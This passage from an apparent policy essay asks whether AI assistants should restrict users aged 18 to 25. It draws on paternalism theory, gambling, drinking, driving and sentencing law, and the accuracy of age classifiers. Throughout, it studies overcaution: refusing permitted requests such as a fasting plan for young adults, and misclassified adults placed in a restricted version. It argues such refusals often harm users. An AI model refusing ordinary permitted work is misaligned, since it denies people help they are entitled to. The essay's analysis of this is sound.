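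That would be an argument for changing the convention, which a developer can't do alone. At present, people of nineteen can marry, sign contracts and take full-time jobs, so some are still preparing for adult life while others have begun it. An age tier would treat a student who lives with her parents the same as a soldier with a baby. A single refusal also does little to reduce anyone's control over their life. Being refused a fasting plan wouldn't stop either the nineteen-year-old or the forty-year-old from becoming a nurse or moving abroad.

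Franklin-Hall is also mainly concerned with education, and wants parents and teachers to be able to develop more than the minimum competence that society requires of an adult. His argument would support a setting like Study Mode better than a refusal to discuss drugs. But the developer may not need a theory about youth to justify Study Mode. Schapiro notes that adult students who enroll in a class have agreed to let the teacher choose the reading. A university student could agree to Study Mode in the same way.

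Whether protection is justified may also depend on who does the protecting. Schroeder argues that paternalism is treating someone as if you were their parent, and that it is acceptable only within committed, lasting relationships in which people help to shape each other. For example, a parent who pushes a reluctant child to keep working on a project may help form an ambition that later becomes the child's own. Grandparents and coaches have some standing to act this way, but strangers have almost none.

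Schroeder doesn't discuss chatbots, but they fit his account badly. ChatGPT may deeply influence a user who talks to it every day for years, but OpenAI can withdraw a model or close an account, and it has not committed to a particular user's future the way a parent does. On Schroeder's account, a mother may have some room to press her nineteen-year-old to eat, but a company would have much less.

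### Does declining to help interfere at all?

A developer could answer that it isn't overriding anyone's choice, because the nineteen-year-old can fast without ChatGPT's help and can easily find other fasting plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paternalistic act or omission must interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, and it isn't obvious that withholding a list of instructions does.

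The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism makes this defense harder to accept. In a 2000 paper, she argued that people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment for another person's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide, because they think their own judgment is better. They can do this without taking anything away from that person. For example, if a friend asks you to help put up some shelves and you refuse because you think he should learn to do it himself, you are trying to manage his life for him, even though he had no right to your help.

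On Shiffrin's account, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. She argued that a court can decline to enforce an exploitative contract without being paternalistic, because it may simply be unwilling to assist the exploitation. A developer could similarly say that it doesn't want to help plan a dangerous fast. But that reason seems to apply equally at nineteen and at forty, unless the fast is more dangerous for the younger user. If the developer refuses only the nineteen-year-old, because it distrusts young people's judgment, it is acting paternalistically.

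This kind of paternalism can be minor. A refusal does little harm when the user can easily get good information elsewhere, but it does more when the user has nobody else to ask, as is true of some distressed young adults. How the assistant declines also matters. Schapiro describes a strict Kantian view on which deception wrongs people because they can't accept or reject an offer when its real terms are hidden. She adds that doctors owe adult patients the truth, no matter how little the patients know about medicine. An assistant that openly declines to write a schedule therefore treats the nineteen-year-old better than one that writes it but quietly leaves out the important parts.

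Users can easily go elsewhere, which also weakens the third premise, that protection reduces harm. A refusal helps if the user gives up the fast, but it does harm if the user instead follows a worse plan from an online forum that doesn't mention who should never fast. Philosophers can't settle which happens more often, but a protective answer that includes the safety information avoids at least some of the harm.

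### Help for those who err, at little cost to others

The fourth premise, that the benefit outweighs the loss of autonomy, is much easier to defend for mild measures. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) calls a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who would otherwise make a mistake and does little or no harm to everyone else. Examples include sensible default settings and cooling-off periods, which give buyers a few days to change their minds.

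Let *p* be the share of people who would make the mistake, *B* the benefit to each of them, and *C* the cost to each of the others. Leaving out administrative costs and changes in company profits, which Camerer and colleagues also count, the rule does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

This lets us work out when age would change the answer. By the earlier calculation, about 43 percent of people aged eighteen to twenty-one fall below the line for poor self-control under threat, but only 20 percent of people slightly older fall below the same line. If, purely for illustration, the same percentages would make a mistake, a protection would be worthwhile for the younger group if its benefit was more than about 1.3 times its burden, and for the older group if its benefit was more than four times its burden.

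An age tier would make sense only for protections that fall between those two figures. A one-line warning about who should never fast probably helps the people who need it far more than four times as much as it inconveniences everyone else, so users of every age should see it. A refusal that harms an informed user as much as it helps a mistaken one isn't worthwhile for either age group. Suggesting that the user wait until the next morning might help a mistaken user three times as much as it inconveniences an informed one, which would make it worthwhile at nineteen but not at forty.

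The true share of users who would make a serious mistake is unknown and will differ by request. If it is only 2 percent among younger users and 1 percent among older ones, protection would have to help each person who would make the mistake more than 49 times as much as it burdens each person who wouldn't in the younger group, and more than 99 times as much in the older group. Protection can meet those ratios when the mistake could be fatal and the protection is a single sentence, but not when it takes something valuable away from 98 people to help two.

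Better information about individuals would change the case for protection more than age does. Korobkin (2009), in *Libertarian Welfarism*, uses airbags to show why paternalistic laws are often crude. A government that can't practically set a different rule for each buyer must require airbags in every car or in none. If it requires them, it harms buyers who would have been better off spending the money on a trip. An assistant has less of this problem because it can respond differently to each user. If it could use a short question to identify a group in which 80 percent would make a mistake, protecting that group would be worthwhile as long as the benefit to each person who would have made the mistake was more than a quarter of the harm to each of the others.

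The formula weighs lost autonomy like any other harm, which many liberals would reject. Arneson distinguishes the practical objection that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the objection that paternalism violates a right to autonomy, whatever its results. Someone who believes in such a right won't accept a refusal just because its expected benefits outweigh its harms. But they have much less reason to object to a warning, or to a default that the user can change in a few seconds.

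### Everyone is nineteen once

A rule that protected white users more than black users, or women more than men, would permanently divide people into two groups. An age rule is different because people pass through every age. If all users face the same restrictions from eighteen to twenty-five and the same freedom afterwards, nobody gets less freedom than anyone else over a whole life. Franklin-Hall also thinks equality should apply to complete lives.

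The political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure develops this idea in *Justice Across Ages* (2021), but she doesn't think equal shares over a lifetime are enough. She argues that people of different ages should also be able to live together as equals now, so a society can wrong young people by demeaning or excluding them even if today's older people went through the same thing.

The appeal to taking turns is also weaker for AI assistants than for an old and stable institution like school. If OpenAI introduced a rule for users under twenty-six tomorrow, it would never apply to anyone already twenty-six or older. The rule would also have to last eight years before anyone had spent all of ages eighteen to twenty-five under it. OpenAI revised its rules for teenagers within about eight months of publishing them, so different cohorts would probably get quite different treatment.

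Protecting adults because they are young can also insult them by treating them as immature. Franklin-Hall observes that adolescents may resent restrictions but don't generally find them demeaning if adults apply them sincerely and sensibly, partly because everyone understands adolescence as a time of preparation. A nineteen-year-old has been told that this time is over. If ChatGPT gives her mother a fasting plan but tells the daughter she is too young for one, the daughter can reasonably feel insulted, especially if she knows more about nutrition than her mother. The developer could avoid the insult by not telling her the reason, but then it would be hiding how it treats her.

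Extra protection could also deprive young adults of practice in making decisions. Mill thought people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. Franklin-Hall accepts a version of this point even for adolescents. His argument doesn't justify restricting young people who would do better by deciding for themselves, even if the only benefit were learning from their mistakes. This is a good reason to let a nineteen-year-old make a poor budget or a bad travel plan, but not to let them experiment with opioids.

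Protecting young adults from recoverable mistakes could deprive them of years of practice at making decisions. Strict rules for users aged eighteen to twenty-five would move the sudden change from eighteen to twenty-six, and users would reach it with eight fewer years of making such decisions with an assistant's full help.

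## Where has the law treated young adults differently, and did it help?

The law has set age thresholds above eighteen for gambling, drinking, driving and punishment. Some of these rules are old enough for researchers to compare deaths above and below the threshold, which nobody can yet do for AI assistants. The US drinking age of twenty-one has the best supporting evidence. Graduated driving licenses protect the youngest drivers but may shift some of the risk to eighteen-year-olds, and Britain's lower betting limit for young adults is too new to judge. A Massachusetts court reduced punishment for young adults because it considered them less mature, but it did not place more restrictions on them.

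### A lower limit on bets

In 2025, British law limited each bet on online slot machines to £5 for all adults from 9 April, then to £2 for people aged eighteen to twenty-four from 21 May, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*. Each spin must also take at least 2.5 seconds, so a twenty-four-year-old can stake at most £480 in ten minutes, and a twenty-five-year-old £1,200. These limits slow down losses without stopping anyone from playing.

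*Government response to consultation* (2024), from DCMS, the British ministry responsible for gambling, gives several reasons for the lower limit. Young adults have the highest average problem gambling score of any age group and usually have less money to spare. Many are managing money for the first time or have moved away from people who would support them. The ministry also mentions that brain development affects how people perceive risk. This is its weakest reason, because brain research has found nothing distinctive about the age of twenty-five.

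In the operators' data, 2.1 percent of players aged eighteen to twenty-four staked more than £2 on most of their spins, compared with 3.9 percent of older players, so the case for the £2 limit doesn't depend on young adults making bigger bets. The limit makes little difference to most young players. It matters mainly in the rare session when someone starts losing large sums quickly.

DCMS also considered setting one limit for all adults and asking operators to treat youth as a warning sign. Opponents of a separate limit for young adults called it unfair discrimination and worried that young adults would move to illegal sites. But 60 percent of consultation respondents wanted a limit of £2 or less for young adults, and many of them wanted the same limit for everyone.

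The ministry requires operators to apply the £2 limit to everyone if they can't reliably tell customers under twenty-five from older ones. This gives operators a commercial reason to get ages right, and it protects young adults when their age is uncertain.

So far, the overall figures show little sign of an effect. DCMS expected the two limits to reduce operators' takings from online slots by about 5 percent. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) reports that takings from January to March 2026 were 12 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, before the limits began. Active accounts rose by 6 percent, so takings per account also grew by about 6 percent. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) describes similar growth in online casino games over the full year.

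These figures don't show that the limits failed, because takings might have grown even faster without them and the figures combine all age groups. A better test would compare people aged twenty-four with people aged twenty-five before and after May 2025. An official evaluation is using surveys, operators' data and diaries kept by young gamblers. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, expected a report by the end of 2026. Even if it finds that young adults lost less on licensed sites, some may have moved to illegal ones.

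### The drinking age

The United States bans people under twenty-one from buying alcohol. Starting in 1984, Congress threatened to withhold highway funding from states with a lower minimum age, and those states raised it to twenty-one.

Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared deaths among people just under and just over twenty-one. The two groups hardly differ in maturity, education or income, but only the older group can legally buy alcohol. Deaths also change gradually with age for other reasons, so this method, called a regression discontinuity design, fits one trend to the ages below twenty-one and another to the ages above it, then measures the gap between them at twenty-one. A lasting gap there is hard to explain by anything except the law. A brief spike could come from birthday parties, so researchers have to check that the increase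 continues.

The economists Carpenter and Dobkin found that once people could legally buy alcohol at twenty-one, they drank on 21 percent more days and their death rate rose by 9 percent. Deaths in motor vehicle accidents rose by 14 percent, suicides by 15 percent, and deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30 percent. Their 2017 paper, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States*, reports that hospital emergency visits also rose at twenty-one, by about 71 a year for every 10,000 people.

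The jump in deaths at twenty-one shows that legal access to alcohol causes deaths at that age, but not whether the ban prevents deaths or only postpones them. If the first months of legal drinking are dangerous at any age, lowering the limit to eighteen might move the jump to eighteen. Finland introduces access in two steps, and harm rose at both. Finns can buy beer and wine at eighteen but must wait until twenty to buy spirits from shops. *Coming of Age* (Böckerman, Haapanen and Jepsen, 2025) found that deaths and hospital stays rose at eighteen, when Finns can also start driving. At twenty, alcohol-related deaths and accidents rose among men, and the risk of suicide rose among women.

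Other evidence suggests that a higher drinking age does prevent some of the harm. Carpenter and Dobkin (2011), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, combined the comparison at twenty-one with an analysis of drinking ages across states and years. They concluded that a limit of twenty-one clearly reduces drinking and its main harms. Böckerman and colleagues describe a long-term study of Finland's 1969 decision to lower its drinking age from twenty-one to eighteen. People who had been made to wait until twenty or twenty-one had lower rates of alcohol-related illness and death long afterwards. Young people also drank less after Spain raised its drinking age from sixteen to eighteen, but researchers found no effect on hospital stays for alcohol overdoses or road accidents.

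Even a successful ban restricts many people who would have come to no harm. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 twenty-year-olds die each year under a ban on buying alcohol, and that legal access would raise this by 9 percent. The ban would then prevent nine deaths a year for every 100,000 people it restricts, or about one for every 11,000. That may still be worthwhile, since waiting to buy alcohol is a small burden compared with dying. A developer applying the same reasoning to an assistant would need evidence that its restriction prevents any deaths.

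### Learning to drive in stages

Graduated driver licensing lets new drivers take on more dangerous conditions as they gain experience. In the United States, they typically start by driving under supervision, then drive alone but not late at night or with several young passengers, and finally get a full license. Most states stop applying the main restrictions at eighteen.

According to a State of Connecticut summary (2011), Scott Masten and colleagues evaluated these programs in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* by analyzing fatal crashes in every state from 1986 to 2007. They compared programs that restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when states had neither restriction. To show roughly how many crashes are involved, the last column below gives the average rate at each age multiplied by the estimated difference.

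| Driver's age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Difference under strong programs | Approximate change per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 26% lower | 7.3 fewer |
| 17 | 36.9 | 9% lower, not statistically significant | 3.3 fewer |
| 18 | 46.2 | 12% higher | 5.5 more |
| 19 | 44.0 | 5% higher, not statistically significant | 2.2 more |

By these estimates, the increase at eighteen and nineteen cancels almost three-quarters of the reduction at sixteen and seventeen. Masten and colleagues estimated that strong programs were associated with 3 percent fewer fatal crashes across all four ages, but the true figure could range from an 8 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase.

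The offset has at least two possible explanations. Some teenagers may avoid the restrictions by waiting until eighteen to get a license, which would put more beginners on the road at that age. Others may get their full license with too little practice driving at night or with friends. Masten and colleagues didn't establish which explanation is right, and because they compared states rather than assigning programs at random, other differences between the states could also have contributed.

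If beginners wait for the restrictions to end, extending them past eighteen should help. In 2015 Indiana extended its night and passenger restrictions to all new drivers under twenty-one, for their first six months of driving alone. AAA Foundation's *The Effect of Extending Graduated Driver Licensing to Older Novice Drivers* (2019) found no change in the share of these drivers' crashes that happened at night or with passengers. Their overall crash rate rose, but so did the number of crashes among drivers of all ages, probably because people were driving more. New Jersey, which also restricts new drivers under twenty-one, has seen fewer crashes among eighteen-year-olds, so Indiana's results alone aren't enough to dismiss the idea.

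The AAA Foundation also reports that people who get their first license at eighteen to twenty crash about as often as equally inexperienced younger drivers, and much more often than people their own age who have been driving longer. This suggests that, at least up to age twenty, a year or two of extra maturity does little to make up for a lack of practice. It doesn't show how often people who start driving at thirty would crash.

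Northern Ireland has based its new system mainly on experience. The Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026) sets out rules for people of any age who start learning from 1 October 2026. New car drivers must spend at least six months learning, keep a logbook, and display a special plate for two years after passing the test. The only age-based restriction is a limit on carrying passengers between eleven at night and six in the morning, when young passengers are most likely to cause trouble. It applies to new drivers under twenty-four.

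### A chance of parole

In January 2024, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled four to three in *Commonwealth v. Mattis* that the state may not sentence people to life without parole for crimes they committed at eighteen, nineteen or twenty. The majority held that such sentences violate the state constitution's ban on cruel or unusual punishment. People in this group can now ask a parole board for release after they have served a minimum term, but release isn't automatic.

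In this case, parole eligibility depended on whether the defendant had turned eighteen. Sheldon Mattis was eighteen when he gave a gun to seventeen-year-old Nyasani Watt, who used it to kill a teenager in Boston. Courts convicted both of first-degree murder. Watt could apply for parole after fifteen years because he was a minor, but Mattis could not apply at all.

The majority relied on findings that people aged eighteen to twenty have less control over their impulses in emotional situations, are more easily influenced by peers, and are more capable of change than older adults. Laboratory evidence gives the first finding some support, though the average differences are modest. An average difference matters more here than it would for a fasting plan, because the alternative is to decide that a twenty-year-old can never deserve release.

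Some other states have moved in the same direction. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Washington ruled out automatic life sentences without parole for defendants who were nineteen and twenty at the time of their crimes. Michigan's Supreme Court did the same for eighteen-year-olds in 2022 and for nineteen- and twenty-year-olds in 2025. Judges in both states can still impose such a sentence after considering the defendant's youth, whereas Massachusetts has ruled it out for this age group. Under the US Constitution, the line remains at eighteen, where the US Supreme Court put it in 2005 when it banned the death penalty for crimes committed by minors. Federal appeals courts have generally refused to move it.

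It is too early to know what happens to people released because of *Mattis*. The closest evidence concerns people who committed their crimes as minors. Tarika Daftary-Kapur and Tina Zottoli followed 174 such people in Philadelphia whose life sentences courts had reconsidered, and found that about 1 percent had been convicted of a new offense after an average of 21 months. But these people had spent decades in prison, and older people commit fewer crimes, so the result is weak evidence about the maturity of young adults.

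Even if courts treat nineteen-year-olds as less mature, it doesn't follow that assistants should restrict them more. *Mattis* leaves young adults with more possibilities than they had before, and it relies on a later hearing to assess each person. A rule that refused fasting plans to all nineteen-year-olds would reduce their options because of their age, without assessing each person.

### When is an age rule discrimination?

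Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally bars businesses that serve the public from treating adults worse because of their age, even if the service is free. This protection starts at eighteen, so a separate version of ChatGPT for younger teenagers doesn't raise the same problem as one for people aged eighteen to twenty-five.

The Act allows a business to treat people differently by age if it can show that doing so is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. DCMS used this exception to defend the £2 limit, arguing that the evidence of greater gambling harm among young adults "objectively justified" the difference. It could cite data about one product, and the restriction was limited. OpenAI would have a weaker case if it cited general brain research to justify an assistant that was more cautious with young adults about every sensitive subject.

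Preventing eating disorders would presumably count as a legitimate aim for a rule about fasting. It is less clear whether the company could achieve that aim with less discrimination, for instance by asking users of every age whether they have ever had an eating disorder. If that worked about as well, refusing only young adults would be hard to defend. Adding one sentence of safety advice for them would be easier to defend, and a court might not consider it worse treatment.

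In the United States, federal law on businesses open to the public doesn't cover age discrimination by a chatbot company, but state law may. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act guarantees equal access to businesses' services, and the state's courts have applied it to some arbitrary distinctions that the Act doesn't list. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court allowed a claim against the dating app Tinder, which charged users aged thirty and over more for its premium service. Tinder argued that younger users have less money. The court replied, in effect, that age was not an acceptable substitute for income, because some younger users are rich and some older ones are poor.

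An age tier could face a similar objection, because some nineteen-year-olds know more about nutrition than some forty-year-olds. But safety is a stronger reason for an age distinction than marketing, and California courts accept age distinctions that serve an important public policy. A company would probably do best with a narrow rule, evidence of the particular harm, and a way for users to get around the restriction. Courts in Britain and California have yet to settle how these laws apply to differences in an assistant's answers.

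### From goods to advice

The drinking age works because shops that refuse to sell alcohol reduce the amount people can get. When an assistant refuses to explain fasting, the user can still stop eating but lacks information that might have made the fast safer. The drinking age doesn't restrict information, so a nineteen-year-old American who can't buy whiskey can still ask how much of it is dangerous. Evidence that bans on alcohol save lives therefore doesn't directly support bans on answering questions about alcohol.

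People can also replace advice more easily than goods. DCMS worried that gamblers would move to illegal sites. Those sites carry some risk and inconvenience, whereas a web search for a fasting plan is legal and takes a few seconds.

The comparison is closer when the assistant itself supplies the risky product. A user consumes hours of romantic roleplay, for example, much as a gambler consumes spins on a slot machine. The developer controls how long these conversations last, and limiting their length would resemble limiting stakes. The comparison is also closer if an assistant can bet or invest for the user, because the developer can then cap the money at risk. Britain's experience suggests that such a cap can apply to young adults without barring them from the activity, but it's too early to tell whether the cap reduces harm.

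The more general lesson of driving laws is that protection can leave people less prepared for when it ends. A developer could reduce this problem by giving users more help as they show more understanding, as driving programs do with supervised practice. But a driving examiner can watch someone drive, whereas an assistant usually has only the user's own account of what they know.

### Where chatbot laws draw the line

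JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's legislative commission on technology, counts sixteen US states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Many follow California, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for conversations about suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Congress has not passed a chatbot law, although the House has passed a bill on children's online safety.

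JCOTS describes rules for all users and extra rules for minors, but no chatbot law that sets a separate age line above eighteen. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes age checks for all users, doesn't describe one either. Both reports summarize the laws rather than reproduce them, so a small exception is possible, but American legislators clearly haven't concentrated on young adults.

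A state that wanted to restrict what assistants tell nineteen-year-olds would also risk a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. JCOTS notes that lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot's output counts as speech and whether users have a right to receive it. Governments can generally restrict what minors see more than what adults see, so a rule for young adults would probably be harder to defend than one for minors. A developer that chose the same restriction would not face this objection, because the First Amendment limits governments, not private companies.

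JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, and one of its recommendations would protect young adults without identifying them. By default, chatbots would be less flattering and less humanlike for everyone, and would not engage in romantic or sexual conversation. Adults of any age could create an account and turn those features on.

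## Can an assistant tell that a user is nineteen?

An age tier for young adults requires a way to identify them. The three people who asked ChatGPT for a fasting plan sent the same message, so OpenAI would have to learn their ages from something else. It could use the birth date on the account, how each person uses the product, their other conversations, a face image, an identity document, or a signal from the phone's operating system.

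Only an identity document can reliably show that a user is nineteen rather than seventeen or twenty-nine. Companies use most other methods to find minors, so they check whether a user is under eighteen and don't distinguish among adults of different ages.

| Source of age information | Separates 19 from 17? | Separates 19 from 29? |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date the user types in | Yes, if the user is honest | Yes, if the user is honest |
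| Account behavior | Partly, with unpublished error rates | Unknown |
| Conversation | Sometimes | Often, with many errors |
| Face image | Poorly | Usually |
| Identity document | Yes | Yes |
| Operating-system signal under California's law | Yes, if the age entered at setup is right | No |

### Stated and proven birth dates

Asking for a birth date is easy, but users can lie. A sixteen-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT has a reason to claim to be eighteen, while a nineteen-year-old currently has no such reason because adults of every age get the same product. A separate tier for young adults would give them a reason to lie, so developers can't assume that they would keep entering their birth dates honestly.

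A false age given at sign-up also stays with the account. If a fourteen-year-old signs up as eighteen, the account will list them as twenty-three when they are nineteen. They would leave a tier for users aged eighteen to twenty-five at twenty-two.

An identity document removes most of this doubt. Persona, which verifies ages for ChatGPT, checks the birth date on the document and compares its photo with a selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI never receives the document but receives a birth date or an age estimate. OpenAI may therefore know that a user who has shown Persona a passport is nineteen.

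But few adults have any reason to verify their age. ChatGPT's settings don't offer verification to accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. If OpenAI based a tier only on verified birth dates, it would mainly cover young adults whom the system had once mistaken for children.

### What the phone passes on

As enacted in 2025, California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires companies such as Apple and Google, from January 2027, to ask for an age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device. An app can then request a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under thirteen, thirteen to fifteen, sixteen or seventeen, and eighteen or over.

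The signal distinguishes a nineteen-year-old from a seventeen-year-old, but not from someone of twenty-nine or ninety. The law doesn't require anyone to check the birth date entered at setup against a document, so a false one would affect every app that relies on the signal.

Legislators could add a bracket for ages eighteen to twenty-five, and the operating system would often have the information already. But a betting app could then learn which of its customers were in that bracket as easily as an assistant could, and companies that want to sell to inexperienced people could use the signal to find them.

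### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under eighteen. The model bases this estimate on how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page also lists the general topics the user talks about as an input.

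The estimate can override the stated birth date. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer experience. An adult placed there by mistake can correct this through Persona, after which OpenAI stops predicting that account's age.

All the behavioral signals of age are indirect. Someone who asks about algebra at four o'clock on weekdays could be a pupil, a parent or a tutor. A first-year university student who has a new account, stays up late and is revising for exams probably looks much like a student in the last year of school.

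Some adults are mistakenly given the teenage version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adult subscribers and suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics might be responsible. The complaints don't show how often the error happens, because adults who were placed correctly had no reason to complain.

OpenAI already gives some young adults extra protection. A nineteen-year-old whose habits look like a seventeen-year-old's gets the teenage version until they prove their age or the estimate changes. This accidental graduated approach selects people because they seem young, which may have little to do with whether they are at risk.

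### What the 12 percent figure leaves out

Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* also cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of about 12 percent for minors classed as adults. That figure covers only minors, so it doesn't establish the system's overall accuracy or the share of adults it misclassifies.

A system like this typically gives each account a score and treats everyone above some cutoff as a minor. Lowering the cutoff catches more minors but also puts more adults in the teenage version. The 12 percent figure is the share of minors missed at the cutoff OpenAI was using, and it doesn't measure how many adults were misplaced. A system that put 88 percent of accounts in the teenage version at random would also miss 12 percent of minors, but it would misplace 88 percent of adults.

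The error rate among adults matters because there are so many of them. Suppose 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week alongside the roughly 100 million minors. The system would correctly place 88 million minors in the teenage version. If it misplaced 2 percent of adults, the teenage version would also contain 18 million adults. If it misplaced 10 percent, it would contain 90 million adults, more than the 88 million minors placed there.

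An age-prediction system's average error rate for all adults could hide a much higher rate among the youngest. Suppose people aged eighteen and nineteen make up 5 percent of adult users, and the system mistakes 40 percent of them for minors but only 1 percent of older adults. It would misclassify about 3 percent of adults overall. These numbers are invented, but a pattern like this is likely because the youngest adults are the most similar to seventeen-year-olds.

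### Guessing from conversation

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence about young adults. Zaman and Garimella analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had reported their ages. They used a filter to remove messages stating facts such as the user's age or gender, then asked a language model, Llama 3.3, to place each person in one of four age brackets.

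The model correctly identified 69 percent of the users aged eighteen to twenty-four. Sixty percent of the people it placed in that bracket belonged there. These figures imply that it placed about 27 percent of the older users in the youngest bracket. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged forty-five or over.

It also needed a lot of text. For users whose correct age bracket it eventually settled on, it typically had to process 70 percent of their history first. An assistant would often have to answer a new user's question about fasting long before it had that much text.

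OpenAI could probably do better, because it could use a newer model, keep the messages in which users state their age, and add account data. But the participants came from an online work platform and were younger and more comfortable with technology than the general population, so the results may not apply to other users. Because the sample contained no minors, the experiment also can't show whether the model would distinguish a nineteen-year-old from a seventeen-year-old.

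*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems could tell users under eighteen from adults. The researchers generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese, including some with adults who were easy to mistake for minors, such as university students and people preparing for professional exams. In the test conversations, nobody stated their age directly. The best system found 90 percent of the minors, and 94 percent of the speakers it classed as minors were minors.

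That is a good result for difficult material, but half of the speakers in the test were minors. Judging by the figures, the system misclassified about 6 percent of the adults. If only one speaker in ten were a minor and the error rates stayed the same, nearly four in ten of the people it flagged as minors would be adults. Real conversations could also be harder to classify than artificial ones.

People find the task difficult too. Zhang and colleagues gave fifty adults a set of forty conversations that contained more hard cases than usual. The adults were right 73 percent of the time overall and 55 percent on five borderline conversations, barely better than chance.

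*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used a program to find online posts by people aged thirteen to seventeen. The program found 74 percent of the teenage posts, and 95 percent of the posts it labeled as teenage were counted as correct. But nobody had verified the ages of the people who wrote the posts, so these scores don't show how often the program was right about a person's real age.

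A classifier that estimates age from language will tend to be least reliable near eighteen and twenty-six, the ages where the rule changes, because people's language changes gradually as they age. Tang (2025), in *Aged to Perfection*, trained programs on transcripts of British conversations. The best one sorted speakers into five age groups, including thirteen to nineteen and twenty to thirty-five, with 73 percent accuracy, and most of its mistakes occurred at the edges of the groups.

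### Guessing from a voice

A user's voice gives an assistant another clue to their age. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children aged five to eleven to several language models. Depending on the model and the recording, 2.5 to 42.5 percent of answers put the child over thirteen. Every model that gave usable answers placed some of the children over eighteen.

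The recordings included no teenagers or adults, but models that can mistake an eight-year-old for an adult seem unlikely to tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old. The models still judged age better from the recordings than from transcripts of the same speech. Given only transcripts, two of them judged more than half of the eight- to eleven-year-olds to be over thirteen.

Stewart and colleagues also show why a single error rate can mislead. In one set of tests with background noise, Google's Gemini was wrong in about 6 percent of its answers, but it misjudged about 68 percent of the children at least once in 27 attempts. A user who can restart an age check may need only one mistake to pass it.

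Error rates also depend on how a product treats a model's refusals to answer. On one set of short recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly judged children to be over thirteen in about 43 percent of the answers it gave. That error rate would fall to 15 percent if a product treated every refusal as indicating a child, and rise to 80 percent if it treated every refusal as indicating an older user. OpenAI's cautious default will similarly make its error rate look lower among minors and higher among adults.

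### Guessing from a face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested age-estimation software from six developers for its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* in 2024. On a large set of visa photographs, the most accurate program was off by 3.1 years on average, down from 4.3 years in a similar test a decade earlier. Newer software may do better, and errors at nineteen may differ from the average for all ages.

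If the estimates follow a bell curve around a person's true age, software with an average error of 3.1 years would judge about 40 percent of people who had just turned nineteen to be under eighteen, and the same share of people who had just turned seventeen to be over eighteen. It would separate nineteen-year-olds from twenty-nine-year-olds much more reliably, with only about 10 percent of each group on the wrong side of a cutoff at twenty-four.

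A company that wants to keep minors out can set the cutoff higher, much as many British shops ask anyone who looks under twenty-five for identification before selling them alcohol. With a cutoff at twenty-five, only about 2 percent of seventeen-year-olds and 6 percent of nineteen-year-olds would get through on their face alone. The other 94 percent of nineteen-year-olds would need a document to show that they were adults.

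Face estimates are also less reliable for some groups. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that commercial software classed some people with Down syndrome in their twenties and thirties as aged three to nine or ten to nineteen. In a comparison group of photographs of famous people, the software sometimes guessed too low but never gave an adult a child's age range. An adult with Down syndrome might therefore be unable to use a selfie to leave ChatGPT's teenage version and have to show a document instead.

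### When most users are older

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 adult users, of whom 30 percent are aged eighteen to twenty-five. A classifier flags 80 percent of these young adults and 20 percent of everyone older:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 25 | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Over 25 | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 people flagged, 140, or 37 percent, are over twenty-five. The classifier is right about 80 percent of each age group, but there are many more older users, so its mistakes about them make up a large share of the people it flags. To bring that share below 10 percent while still finding 240 young adults, the developer would have to cut the error rate among older users from 20 percent to less than 4 percent.

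Zaman and Garimella found worse rates than those in the example. A model that identified 69 percent of the young adults and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the older users would flag 207 young adults and 189 older users, so almost half of the people flagged would be too old for the tier.

The same classifier would also do worse in a product with fewer young users. If only 10 percent of a workplace assistant's users were young adults, the classifier in the example would flag 80 young adults and 180 older people, so more than two-thirds of those flagged would be over twenty-five. A developer therefore can't test a classifier on one product and assume the results will hold for another.

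How much these mistakes matter depends on how the assistant responds to flagged users. If it adds one sentence of safety advice, 140 older people lose a few seconds. If it refuses their requests, the developer has withheld help from 140 people the rule was never meant to cover, and 60 young adults have received no protection.

### Misleading cues

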